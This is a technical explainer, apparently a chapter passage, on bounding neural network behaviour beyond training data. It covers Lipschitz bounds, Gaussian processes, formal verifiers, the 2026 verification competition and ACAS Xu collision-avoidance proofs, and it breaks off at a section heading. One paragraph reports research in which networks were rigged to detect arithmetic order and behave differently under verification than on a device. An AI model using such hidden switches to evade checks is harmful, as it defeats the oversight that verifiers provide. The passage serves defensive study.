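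Other knowledge about the true function can narrow the interval. If the function never decreases, its value at 3 is at least 1, and the interval shrinks to between 1 and 5. Beliakov's software has an option for this. Measurement noise widens the interval. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) describes a version for noise of limited size, which moves each limit outwards by the largest possible noise. If the noise has no maximum size, the interval can't be certain to contain the true value.

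The method needs no training, but each prediction requires measuring the distance to every stored example. The main difficulty is choosing L, because Huang and colleagues state the guarantee only for an L at least as large as the true constant. Suppose the true constant is 3, and the function equals x up to x = 1 and then climbs at a slope of 3. It passes through both examples but reaches 7 at x = 3, above the upper limit of 5 calculated with a smaller L.

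### Why samples cannot prove the constant

The true constant is at least as large as the steepest slope between any two examples. A finite sample can't rule out a larger constant, because the function could have a narrow spike between two examples and still agree with all of them. In the example above, the only slope is 1, so the data fit a constant of 1, 3 or 3 million equally well. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that the data can give a lower confidence bound on L but not an upper one, unless the sample includes every possible input.

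In practice, people often estimate L and treat the estimate as a bound. *Control of nonlinear systems* (2014) suggests a value slightly larger than the smallest one the data allow. In the example that might be 1.1, which gives an interval of −1.2 to 3.2 at x = 3 and misses the steeper function by even more. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes a known constant, and calls this reasonable because many methods estimate it from data. But an estimate can be too low, and then the deterministic guarantee may not hold. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, points out that some such constant must exist under mild conditions, but a guarantee also needs its value. Huang (2023), in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, names the dependence on L as one of the main practical drawbacks of these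 methods.

The same reasoning also works for a neural network that has a known Lipschitz constant of its own. If the network is off by e at the nearest training example, and that example is at distance d, its error at the new input is at most

e + (L + L_network)·d.

*Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) gives a more detailed bound of this kind for a network called K-DAREK. The slope of part of the network is limited during training. Without that limit, the average bound grew from about 10 to about 2,400 because the network's own constant was no longer controlled.

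They also tested what happens when L is too small. The network learned 10 cos x from noisy data, and they computed its error bound using their estimate of L, half that estimate and a tenth of it.

| L used, as a share of the estimate | Average bound | Test points where the truth was outside the bound | Typical error of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.98 | 1.5% | 0.583 |
| 50% | 2.32 | 6.6% | 0.582 |
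| 10% | 0.52 | 44.5% | 0.582 |

Ataei and colleagues attribute the 1.5% to the noise. The predictions were equally accurate in all three cases, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown that L was too small.

The best source for L is knowledge of the system. A heater's maximum power limits how fast a tank can warm up, whatever the samples look like. In a simulated driving task, Ataei and colleagues derived L from the car's equations of motion.

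### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process replaces the hard limit on slope with probabilities. Before training, it treats the true function as random, with a specified average and spread at every input. A formula called the kernel determines how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related. A common kernel sets the correlation between two inputs at distance d to exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the length scale. Bayes' rule then combines these assumptions with the training examples.

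If the average is 0, the standard deviation is 1 and the examples have no noise, the prediction at x has

mean = kᵀK⁻¹y and variance = 1 − kᵀK⁻¹k,

where y lists the training outputs, K holds the correlations among the training inputs, and k holds the correlations between x and each of them. Far from the data, every entry of k goes to zero. The mean then returns to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, the values it had before any data arrived.

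Unlike a Gaussian process interval, a Lipschitz interval keeps growing with distance from the data. The table compares the two for the examples (0, 0) and (1, 1). The Gaussian process intervals extend three standard deviations on either side of the mean.

| Input | Lipschitz, L = 2 | Gaussian process, ℓ = 1 | Gaussian process, ℓ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.03 to 1.07 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
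| 3 | −3 to 5 | −2.8 to 3.2 | 2.2 to 3.1 |
| 10 | −17 to 19 | −3 to 3 | −1.1 to 4.5 |

If the true function is y = x, its value at 10 is outside both Gaussian process intervals. The interval in the last column is surprisingly narrow at x = 3 because using a length scale of 5 means assuming that the function bends slowly. The interval is a good one if the function does bend slowly, but otherwise its stated probability means very little. Software usually fits ℓ to the training data, which can't show how the function behaves elsewhere.

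Some work uses a Gaussian process to avoid having to know L. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) uses one to derive a limit on how fast the model's error can vary. This replaces the assumption about L with one about the kernel, which may be easier to defend in some applications but is no easier to prove.

Ataei and colleagues compared the two approaches on five simple curves, each with an added bump of height 10. They removed all training data between −3 and 3, where most of the bump was, and checked how often the true value fell outside each method's bound in that gap. The Gaussian process missed no points on four curves and 7.5% of points on the fifth. It may have been helped by the bump having the same bell shape as its kernel. K-DAREK missed no points on any curve, but its average bound was between 12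 and 24 times as wide as the Gaussian process's. Two neural networks that use an approximate Gaussian process as their last layer missed between 54% and 98% of the points.

A valid bound can also be too wide to be useful. In another of their tests, on cos x with 1,000 examples, the Gaussian process had an average bound of 0.02, and the true value fell outside its bound at 36% of test points, even though the examples covered the whole range. K-DAREK's bounds held at every test point, but they averaged 2.07. Anyone who knew that the cosine stays between −1 and 1 could have predicted 0 everywhere with a bound of 1.

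The computation needed to fit an exact Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of examples, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times the computation. In *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022) add that Gaussian processes often predict less accurately than neural networks. They instead train a neural network's uncertainty to return to a preset value, using artificial inputs placed just outside the data. This worked well in their experiments, but they have no proof that it works everywhere.

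### Classifiers that lose confidence with distance

For a classifier, a sensible default is an even split between the classes. Meinke and Hein get this by adding two density models to an ordinary network. One, p_in, describes the training images. The other, p_out, describes images in general, and they fitted it to a large collection of small pictures. Each is a sum of 100 bell-shaped bumps. With M classes, the confidence in class y is

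(p_net(y)·p_in(x) + p_out(x)/M) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x)),

where p_net(y) is the network's own confidence. Near the training data p_in is much larger, and the result is close to what the network gave. Where p_out is much larger, every class gets about 1/M. The ranking of the classes never changes, so the correction can't turn a right answer into a wrong one.

The guarantee depends on every bump in p_out being wider than every bump in p_in, which the training procedure enforces. A wide bump falls off more slowly than a narrow one, so p_out is larger than p_in far enough out in every direction.

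Suppose the input has ten dimensions, there are ten classes, and p_in and p_out are Gaussians with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 2. The ratio of p_in to p_out at distance D from the centre is then 2¹⁰·exp(−3D²/8). If the network is 100% confident, the corrected confidence is 96% at distance 3.2, where a typical training example lies, 75% at distance 4, 17% at distance 5 and 10.1% at distance 6. More generally, for any tolerance ε, Meinke and Hein's theorem gives a distance from the training data beyond which no class has a confidence above (1 + ε)/M, where M is the number of classes.

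They also prove a bound that covers every point in a ball. It combines the highest value p_in could have anywhere in the ball with the lowest value p_out could have. In the ten-input example, for a ball of radius 1 around a point at distance 8, it limits the confidence to 10.05%. For a radius of 2, the limit rises to 83%, although the true maximum in that ball is 10.1%. The bound is loose because it takes p_in at the near edge of the ball and p_out at the far edge, and no single point is at both.

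To test the method, Meinke and Hein took 200 images of random noise for each of five datasets and found the largest ball around each image in which the bound kept the confidence below 1.1 times an even split across the classes. They then searched these balls for images to which other classifiers gave higher confidence than they gave to half of their ordinary images. The search succeeded every time against an ordinary network, on all five datasets. It succeeded in at most 3.5% of cases against the best alternative, a network trained to resist such searches, but that network had no proven bound. The new classifier's error rate was 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's on four of the datasets. On the hardest dataset, which has 100 classes, the new classifier's error rate was 25.9% and the ordinary network's was 23.3%.

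The proof is much less helpful for unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) notes that the bounds don't extend to inputs fairly close to the training distribution, such as everyday photographs from a different collection than the one the classifier trained on. During training, its method, GOOD, computes an upper limit on the classifier's confidence around each of many unfamiliar images and pushes that limit down. This gives guarantees for closer images but lowers accuracy considerably. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) loses less accuracy by training a separate network with provable limits to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and combining it with an ordinary classifier. Both methods' guarantees cover only small regions around particular images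 that someone has checked.

### Output layers that can only give allowed values

Some applications need only a guarantee that the output stays within a permitted set. Clipping provides this when the output is a single number. *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* (Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues, 2020) presents ConstraintNet, which provides it for more complicated sets. ConstraintNet's last layer has no adjustable parameters and can produce only allowed values, so the guarantee holds for every input and for any weights training might produce.

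If the allowed set is a triangle, the earlier layers produce three scores, one for each corner. Softmax turns these into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the corners, which always lies inside the triangle. The same method works for any convex shape with a finite number of corners. For a car's acceleration, the shape could be the interval from −5 to 2 metres per second squared, whose corners are its two endpoints. Scores of 1 and 0 then give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and an output of about −3.1. The output can get arbitrarily close to a corner but never reaches it, so a designer who needs full braking at −5 would need to put that corner slightly beyond −5.

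The set of allowed outputs can change from one input to the next. Brosowsky and colleagues use such changing constraints to locate the eyes and nose in a photograph. The network also receives a box around the face, and its last layer keeps all three points inside the box and the eyes above the nose. During training, they pair each photograph with randomly chosen constraints that the right answer satisfies, so the network learns to give the same answer under different constraints.

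The proof takes the allowed set as given. In the face example, a separate detector might supply the box. If the detector fails on an unfamiliar photograph and draws the box around a lamp, the layer will place the eyes inside that box, on the lamp. Even with a correct box, the points can be anywhere inside it as long as they respect the ordering.

Beliakov's option for functions that never decrease can fail in a similar way. It forces the fitted curve to rise or stay level for every input, even if the true function decreases outside the data.

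### Choosing between them

If the rest of the system can handle any value in a known range, a constrained output layer is usually enough. It needs no assumption about the true function and loses little accuracy as long as the range contains the right answers.

A radial network or a Gaussian process makes sense when some default output is safe to act on. Suppose a network adds a correction to a conventional controller's command. If the designer fixes the network's default at zero, the conventional controller acts alone far from the data. This may be the most practical use of these models, because nobody has to know how wrong the prediction is.

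Bounding the error requires Lipschitz interpolation or a similar method, with a Lipschitz constant L that comes from knowledge of the system. This often reduces accuracy. Ataei and colleagues compared K-DAREK with a Gaussian process on six real datasets, including concrete strength and aircraft wing noise, using all the numerical inputs. K-DAREK's bounds held at every test point in five datasets and failed at 0.75% of points in the sixth. But its typical error was higher than the Gaussian process's on all six, by 8% to 78%. On white wine ratings, its error was 0.91, while always guessing the average would give an error of about 1.

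Local models also cannot extrapolate correctly, whereas Aguilar and colleagues' network did once it received sin x and cos x as inputs. An engineer who knows the form of the true function should build it into the model.

With many inputs, error bounds based on distance need far too much data. Suppose L is 1 and every input runs from 0 to 1. To keep the worst error below 0.1, every possible input must be within 0.1 of an example. On an evenly spaced grid, this takes 5 examples with one input, 64 with two, 729 with three, about 250,000 with five and about a trillion with ten. Choosing the examples more cleverly helps less than one might hope. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz studied how many samples it takes to find the maximum of a function with a known L and certify it to within ε. With d inputs, the best possible number is nearly proportional to

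∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + ε)^d.

This is small if the function is far below its maximum almost everywhere, but about 1/ε^d if the function is nearly flat, where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs and ε = 0.1, that is ten billion.

Estimating the Lipschitz constant L also gets harder as the number of inputs, d, grows. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the chance that an estimate from n random samples is too low by more than δ. Under its assumptions, the chance is at most 3·exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)), where κ also depends on d. With δ = 0.1, the factor δ^(2d−1) is 0.1 for one input and one billionth for five.

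As with envelopes, engineers can work with a few features instead of the full input, which makes the distances smaller and the data denser. But the true function must then be Lipschitz in those features. If two inputs have the same features but different correct answers, the distance between them is zero and no Lipschitz constant is large enough.

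## Computing every output a network can give over a region

Local models get their guarantees from how they use distance to the data. An ordinary ReLU network has no such guarantee built in, but it is a fixed formula, so anyone with the weights can work out what it does on untried inputs. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every output the network can give for a stated set of inputs. It uses only the weights, so it needs no training examples from that input set.

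Like the proof for the clipped x² network, the results are certain and assume nothing about the true function, but they can't show that an output is correct.

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a network satisfies a given property for every input in a region. It either proves the property, returns a counterexample (an input in the region that violates it), or stops without an answer. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time.

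### Interval propagation by hand

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to verify on paper:

y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The region is the unit square, so both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose y must never exceed 1.2. Random tests can't prove this, however many there are. Interval propagation sends the whole square through the network at once:

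1. x₁ − x₂ is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 1 − 0 = 1.
2. x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at least −1 and at most 1.
3. A ReLU turns the interval from −1 to 1 into the interval from 0 to 1.
4. The sum of the two ReLUs is therefore between 0 and 2.

This proves y ≤ 2, which isn't enough. The true range of y is 0 to 1. The bound is loose because the method treats the two ReLUs as if they had separate inputs, but the first reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0, and the second only when x₂ is 1. In a deep network, this looseness builds up from layer to layer.

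Cutting the region into smaller pieces tightens the bound. Suppose we cut the range of x₂ into n equal slices. In the slice from k/n to (k + 1)/n, the first ReLU is at most 1 − k/n and the second is at most (k + 1)/n, so y is at most 1 + 1/n. Two slices give a bound of 1.5, and five give 1.2, which completes the proof. The bound is above 1 for every n, so no number of slices can prove that y ≤ 1, although it is true.

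Cutting x₁ instead would not help, because the slice containing x₁ = 1 still has an upper bound of 2. A verifier therefore has to choose carefully which inputs to cut. Cutting every input into five parts would produce about ten million boxes for ten inputs, and far too many to check for an image.

*Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes a method that uses random samples to decide where to cut. The network can reach any output that a sample produced, so if the computed range of a box lies inside the range of outputs already seen, cutting that box further can't change the result. In the example, y is at most 0.8 wherever x₁ is below 0.4. Once the samples have produced outputs from 0 to 0.95, the verifier doesn't need to cut that part of the square and can concentrate on larger values of x₁.

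### Linear bounds, branch and bound, and exact solvers

Intervals lose track of which inputs a unit depends on. Linear bounds keep this information by bounding each ReLU with a straight line. If z lies between −1 and 1, then relu(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2, which is the line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + 1/2 ≤ 1.5.

The x₂ terms cancel, so a single pass over the whole square gives the bound that took two slices to reach with intervals. CROWN, one of the methods Everett describes, does this for entire networks. It computes one linear function that is never below the network's output in the region and another that is never above it. A simple formula then gives the largest and smallest values of these functions over the region.

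The bounds get looser as the region grows. If a ReLU's input runs from −u to u, the straight line used as its upper bound is up to u/2 too high. That is 0.5 for inputs between −1 and 1, but 0.05 for inputs between −0.1 and 0.1. A ReLU that stays on, or stays off, throughout the region adds no error. In a very small region most ReLUs stay on or stay off, so the network is close to a single linear formula.

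If the bound isn't tight enough, a verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately, which is known as branch and bound. The cases can be smaller boxes, like the slices above, or they can be the on and off states of a ReLU. Splitting on the ReLUs in the example gives three cases:

- If the first ReLU is off, y equals the second ReLU, which is at most 1.
- If the first is on and the second is off, y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
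- If both are on, y = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1.

Together they prove y ≤ 1, the exact maximum. But the number of cases can double with every ReLU that might be on or off. With 300 such ReLUs, there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Many are impossible, and a good bound can rule out a large group at once, but the number of cases still grows exponentially in the worst case.

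The number of inputs also matters. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla et al., 2025) cites an upper limit on how many linear pieces a ReLU network can have. This limit grows roughly as the width of the widest layer raised to the power of the number of inputs times the number of layers. For six layers of 50 units, it is about 10²⁰ with two inputs and 10⁵¹ with five.

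Exact solvers work through all the cases. Mixed-integer programming, for example, gives each undecided ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1. Everett notes that the exact problem is NP-complete, so all known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case, and that exact solvers are often too slow for networks of a reasonable size. Most leading verifiers therefore use linear bounds with branch and bound, and some use an exact solver for small networks.

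When a property is false, an engineer may want to know how often it fails. The answer depends on the distribution of inputs the engineer assumes. In the example, y ≤ 0.9 fails on 5.25% of the square, which is also the failure rate if inputs are spread evenly. If x₁ is always above 0.95 in use, the property fails every time. Kofnov and colleagues compute guaranteed upper and lower limits on such probabilities by adding up the contributions of the linear pieces.

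### Running the network on every possible input

Verifiers need bounds on a network's outputs because a region contains infinitely many inputs. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, avoid this problem by rounding each input to the nearest value on a fixed grid before it reaches the network. The network then receives only a finite number of different inputs, and a computer can run it on all of them.

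In the small example, rounding both inputs to the nearest tenth leaves 121 grid points, and the largest output at any of them is 1. This proves y ≤ 1 for every point in the square, because the rounding step moves each point to a grid point before it reaches the network.

Jia and Rinard tested the method on networks of the kind used in ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The networks have five inputs, with 32 grid values for the distance to the other aircraft, 41 for each of two angles and 4 for each of two speeds, which makes 860,672 combinations. A single processor core ran the larger of two test networks on all of them in 0.866 seconds. An engineer can then check any number of properties against the stored outputs. ReluVal, an earlier verifier, took 171 seconds to analyse one property of the same network. Only 60 grid points fall within that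 property's region, and running the network on them took 0.002 seconds.

However, the two proofs cover different functions, because rounding the inputs changes the network's outputs. In the example, rounding moves (0.94, 0.26) to (0.9, 0.3), which lowers the output from 0.88 to 0.8. The output also jumps wherever an input crosses from one grid value to the next. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable for collision avoidance because the networks replace a large table of precomputed scores, and using the nearest table entry had worked well in simulation.

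The method is too slow for networks with many inputs. With ten values per input, ten inputs give ten billion grid points, which would take just under three hours at the speed above. Twenty inputs would take about three million years.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Developers of verifiers compare their tools every year in the VNN-COMP competition, where the organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It had also won the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

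In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, which Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, was third.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Region | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
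|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve (control systems) | 1,000 to 4,000 | The whole bounded state space, 2 to 6 inputs | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of flight conditions, 5 inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Every pixel value of one image, changed by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| MetaRoom (indoor robots) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Camera moved by about 0.01 mm or turned by about 0.00025 degrees | 93 | 6 | 1 |
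| VGG-16 | 138 million | Limited changes to between one pixel and all pixels of one image | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The cersyve benchmark comes closest to a guarantee for inputs that the training data never covered. Each network contains a safety certificate, a function that marks some states of a physical system as safe. The verifier has to prove that every marked state obeys the safety limits and that the system never moves from a marked state to an unmarked one. The proof must cover all states within the bounds, including those far from any training example. Half of the 12 networks failed, and tests on typical states could easily have missed some of those failures.

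VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, is by far the largest network in the table. α,β-CROWN completed 15 of the 18 VGG-16 proofs in 9 to 27 seconds each and the other three in about 18 minutes each.

The vision transformers were harder to verify, although they are about 2,000 times smaller. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and these had only two or three layers. Their units multiply quantities together and apply curved functions, and both operations are harder to bound than ReLUs. The benchmark's designers had also removed images that a basic linear bound could settle and those with counterexamples that a search could find. The 200 test cases were therefore hard ones, and α,β-CROWN, which proved 123 of them, would presumably succeed on a larger share of ordinary images.

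Another benchmark has traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1. No tool proved any of its 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

### Large networks and large regions

In these results, only small networks have proofs over large regions, and the regions for large networks are tiny. In the vision transformer benchmark, the region around an image allows each of 3,072 pixel values to move by 1/255 in either direction. That is about one part in 10⁶⁴⁶⁸ of the space of possible images, so proofs around a billion photographs would still leave almost all of it unexamined. Each region is also centred on a familiar image, so the proofs show that the classifier tolerates small disturbances, which is useful against noise or tampering, but they don't extend to images unlike the training data.

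Konstantin Kaulen's contribution to the 2026 competition gives some idea of how much accuracy drops as the region grows. Kaulen trained image classifiers to be easy to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. In the table below, certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer.

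| Network | Allowed change per pixel value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

Allowing changes four times as large roughly halved certified accuracy and lowered ordinary accuracy by 26 points. Widening the network made it more accurate but harder to verify. Some of the wider network's drop in certified accuracy may be due to the time limit, because the verifier left more than twice as many images undecided for that network.

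Describing images with a few numbers lets a verifier cover a more meaningful set of them. In the competition's cGAN benchmark, one network generates a road scene from five numbers, including the distance to a vehicle ahead, and a second network estimates that distance from the image. The verifier treats both as one network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate stays close to the distance given as input. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 problems, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples, although the combined networks had up to 68 million parameters. The proofs cover only scenes that the first network can generate. They apply to a real camera only if its images are among those scenes, and glare or a dirty lens could easily produce images that are not.

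### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. The competition's organisers counted incorrect results for eight of the 13 tools. These include missing or invalid counterexamples, which are less dangerous than false proofs. Agate had 955 incorrect results, largely because of a late bug in how it wrote counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum 58, mostly on safeNLP, a benchmark of text classifiers. α,β-CROWN had one, and Vibecheck and PyRAT had none.

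These counts probably miss some false proofs. For most problems the organisers don't know the right answer, so they count a proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, searches for violations by sampling and may report a property as proved if it finds none. Its developer says such results are unsound, yet the organisers credited it with 204 proofs.

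A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, in about one second each. α,β-CROWN had failed to settle 77 of them within 100 seconds. ACT may have a better method, but the benchmark's designers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, because they removed nearly all the images with counterexamples. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, so its vision transformer results need an independent check.

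Two of the benchmarks test soundness directly. One turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, and the other hides counterexamples where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. Ladner and colleagues also list requiring verifiers to output proofs as a longer-term goal. A much simpler program could then check each proof, so users would no longer have to trust the verifier.

### A proof about a different network

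Even a verifier without bugs usually proves results about an idealised network that calculates with exact real numbers. Real devices use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every step. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that none of the leading verifiers they know of guarantees the behaviour of the network as it runs on a real device.

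The order of operations can change a result. Single precision, a common number format for neural networks, can't store 16,777,217. If a device works out

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

from left to right, it therefore rounds the first sum to 16,777,216 and gets 0. If it subtracts first, it gets 1.

Many verifiers account for rounding by moving every lower limit down and every upper limit up. A verifier that does this and works from left to right gets a range of 0 to 2, which contains both possible answers, 0 and 1. If it subtracts first, every step is exact and it proves that the answer is 1, but a device that adds first will output 0. On parallel hardware, the order may change from one run to the next.

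An attacker can use a sum like this as a hidden switch, because it gives one result when the verifier calculates it and another on the device. Szász and colleagues misled every verifier they tested by building networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Ordinary networks are less exposed, since nobody has designed them to magnify rounding errors. But the problem doesn't require a rigged network, as Szász and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the order of operations was enough to create inputs that fool a network.

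The competition's judges face the same difficulty when they check counterexamples. In 2026 they ran each one in a single fixed version of the software. If a counterexample broke the property only when they allowed an error of 0.0001 in the output, they gave full points to the tool that found it but didn't penalise tools that had proved the property. This meant two tools could give opposite answers without either losing points.

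There are several ways to handle the difference between the proof's arithmetic and the device's. Jia and Rinard's method avoids the problem if the engineer runs the network on the device at each grid point and the device always calculates in the same order. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) describes verifying the network's program code for every input in the region of interest. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit. An engineer who has such a limit can also leave a margin for the error. If rounding changes the output by at most 0.01, a proof that y ≤ 1.2 without rounding guarantees that y ≤ 1.21 on the device.

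### Properties that leave out what matters

Someone has to write down the property that a verifier checks. This is difficult for images because nobody has a formula for "contains a pedestrian". Most image benchmarks instead check that the label stays the same when the pixels change slightly. A network can pass this check even when its label is wrong, and the vision transformers in the competition mislabel about 40% of ordinary test images.

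Properties for control systems are easier to state because the inputs have physical meanings, but they can still be incomplete. For example, a rule that an aircraft must turn left when another approaches from the right still allows a turn that is too weak, and a rule that covers only one approaching aircraft does not cover two.

Most of these properties also apply to only one output at a time. A controller's output affects its next input, so every output in a series can satisfy the property and the series can still lead to a crash. Ruling that out requires a proof about the closed loop, which is the network and the physical system it steers.

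## A worked case: collision avoidance for aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration leads the development of ACAS X, a family of systems that help aircraft avoid each other. ACAS Xa tells airline pilots to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft to turn. The networks in the last section's ACAS Xu benchmark come from an early prototype. Verifiers can now prove or disprove properties of these networks' individual outputs within two minutes, but nobody showed until 2022 that aircraft following the networks' advice can collide.

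### A table too big for the aircraft

ACAS Xu gives advice once a second. It uses seven facts about an encounter: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advice. It can give five kinds of advice: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees a second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees a second.

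The designers worked out the advice in advance. They modelled an encounter as a series of chance events, with a large penalty for a collision and a small one for an unnecessary alert, and scored every advisory at every point on a grid of situations. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) puts the resulting table at over 2 GB, too large for older aircraft computers, and Pagetti (2023) puts it at 4 GB. A set of 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine time ranges, approximates the table in about 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs.

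The networks are trained on the table's grid points, so the training data doesn't cover anything between them. The real tables were not all public, so Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built two open imitations, HorizontalCAS for turns and VerticalCAS for climbs and descents. HorizontalCAS has 41 grid values for the direction of the intruder, on average 9 degrees apart. At a distance of 10,000 feet, that puts neighbouring grid points about 1,570 feet apart, roughly three times the 500 feet within which a pass counts as a near mid-air collision. Even at the grid points, the networks gave the table's advice 97.9% of the time for HorizontalCAS and 94.9% for VerticalCAS.

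### Why single outputs are not enough

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the ACAS Xu networks should have. One requires a turn whenever the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The verification competition still uses these properties. Ladner and colleagues had tools check four of them on all 45 networks and each of the other six on one network, for a total of 186 problems. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem.

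A network can satisfy the property about turning and still let the aircraft hit the intruder. Suppose it advises a weak left turn, a weak right turn a second later, then left again. Every output is a turn, as the property requires, but the aircraft swings 1.5 degrees one way and 1.5 degrees back, so it flies almost straight ahead. The network can also advise a turn too late. Julian and Kochenderfer call properties like this one sanity checks.

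Researchers call proofs about single outputs open-loop, to distinguish them from proofs about the closed loop of network and aircraft.

### Forwards from the start of an encounter

Julian and Kochenderfer proved closed-loop safety for their two imitations with this procedure:

1. Cut the space of possible situations into small cells.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find every advisory that the network could give anywhere in it.
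3. Mark all the cells in which an encounter can begin.
4. For each marked cell and each advisory possible there, compute where the aircraft could be one second later. Mark every cell that this region touches.
5. Repeat step 4 until a marked cell contains a near mid-air collision, or until the set of marked cells stops changing.

If the set stops changing and contains no collision, it will never contain one, so the proof has no time limit. The procedure is conservative because it treats an advisory that is possible at one point of a cell as possible throughout the cell. A proof of safety therefore applies to the real networks, provided the aircraft move as assumed, but a failure may be a false alarm.

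For VerticalCAS this took 653,600 cells and 5.5 hours of processor time. The assumptions were that the intruder flies level, that the pilot obeys at once, and that an ordinary advisory to climb or descend produces an acceleration of exactly 12.2 feet per second squared. Under these assumptions, the aircraft are at least 390 feet apart in height when they meet horizontally, well above the 100-foot threshold for a near collision. Julian and Kochenderfer then let the acceleration deviate from its assumed value.

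| Allowed deviation (ft/s²) | Smallest possible height difference (ft) | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | Yes |
| 2 | 215 | Yes |
| 4 | 113 | Yes |
| 5 | 101 | Yes |
| 6 | 12 | No |

The proof also failed when the pilot could take up to three seconds to react, even with exact accelerations. Suppose the intruder is just above. The network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an older advisory to climb. Once the aircraft has climbed past the intruder, the network may reverse its advice, just as the pilot may begin to follow the earlier advice to descend. This can repeat until the aircraft meet. Adding a rule against a second reversal restored the proof.

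HorizontalCAS was much harder to verify. The proof took 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, even with speeds fixed at 200 feet per second for the aircraft with the system and 185 for the intruder. With exact turns and an intruder flying straight, it guarantees a separation of 1,046 feet. That guarantee no longer held when the turn rates could vary slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks to give alerts more readily, and the new proof held for turn-rate deviations of 0.2 degrees a second, but the system also alerted more often. They could not prove safety with a 5% error in the intruder's position, or when the two aircraft had the same speed.

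Clavière and colleagues tried a forward proof on the ACAS Xu prototype that also covers the time between one piece of advice and the next. They fixed the speeds at 700 and 600 feet per second, with both aircraft at the same height and the intruder appearing 8,000 feet away. After 12 days they had proved safety for 90.3% of the possible starting situations. The other 9.7% might contain real collisions, or the computed regions might have been too loose to prove safety.

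### Backwards from the collision

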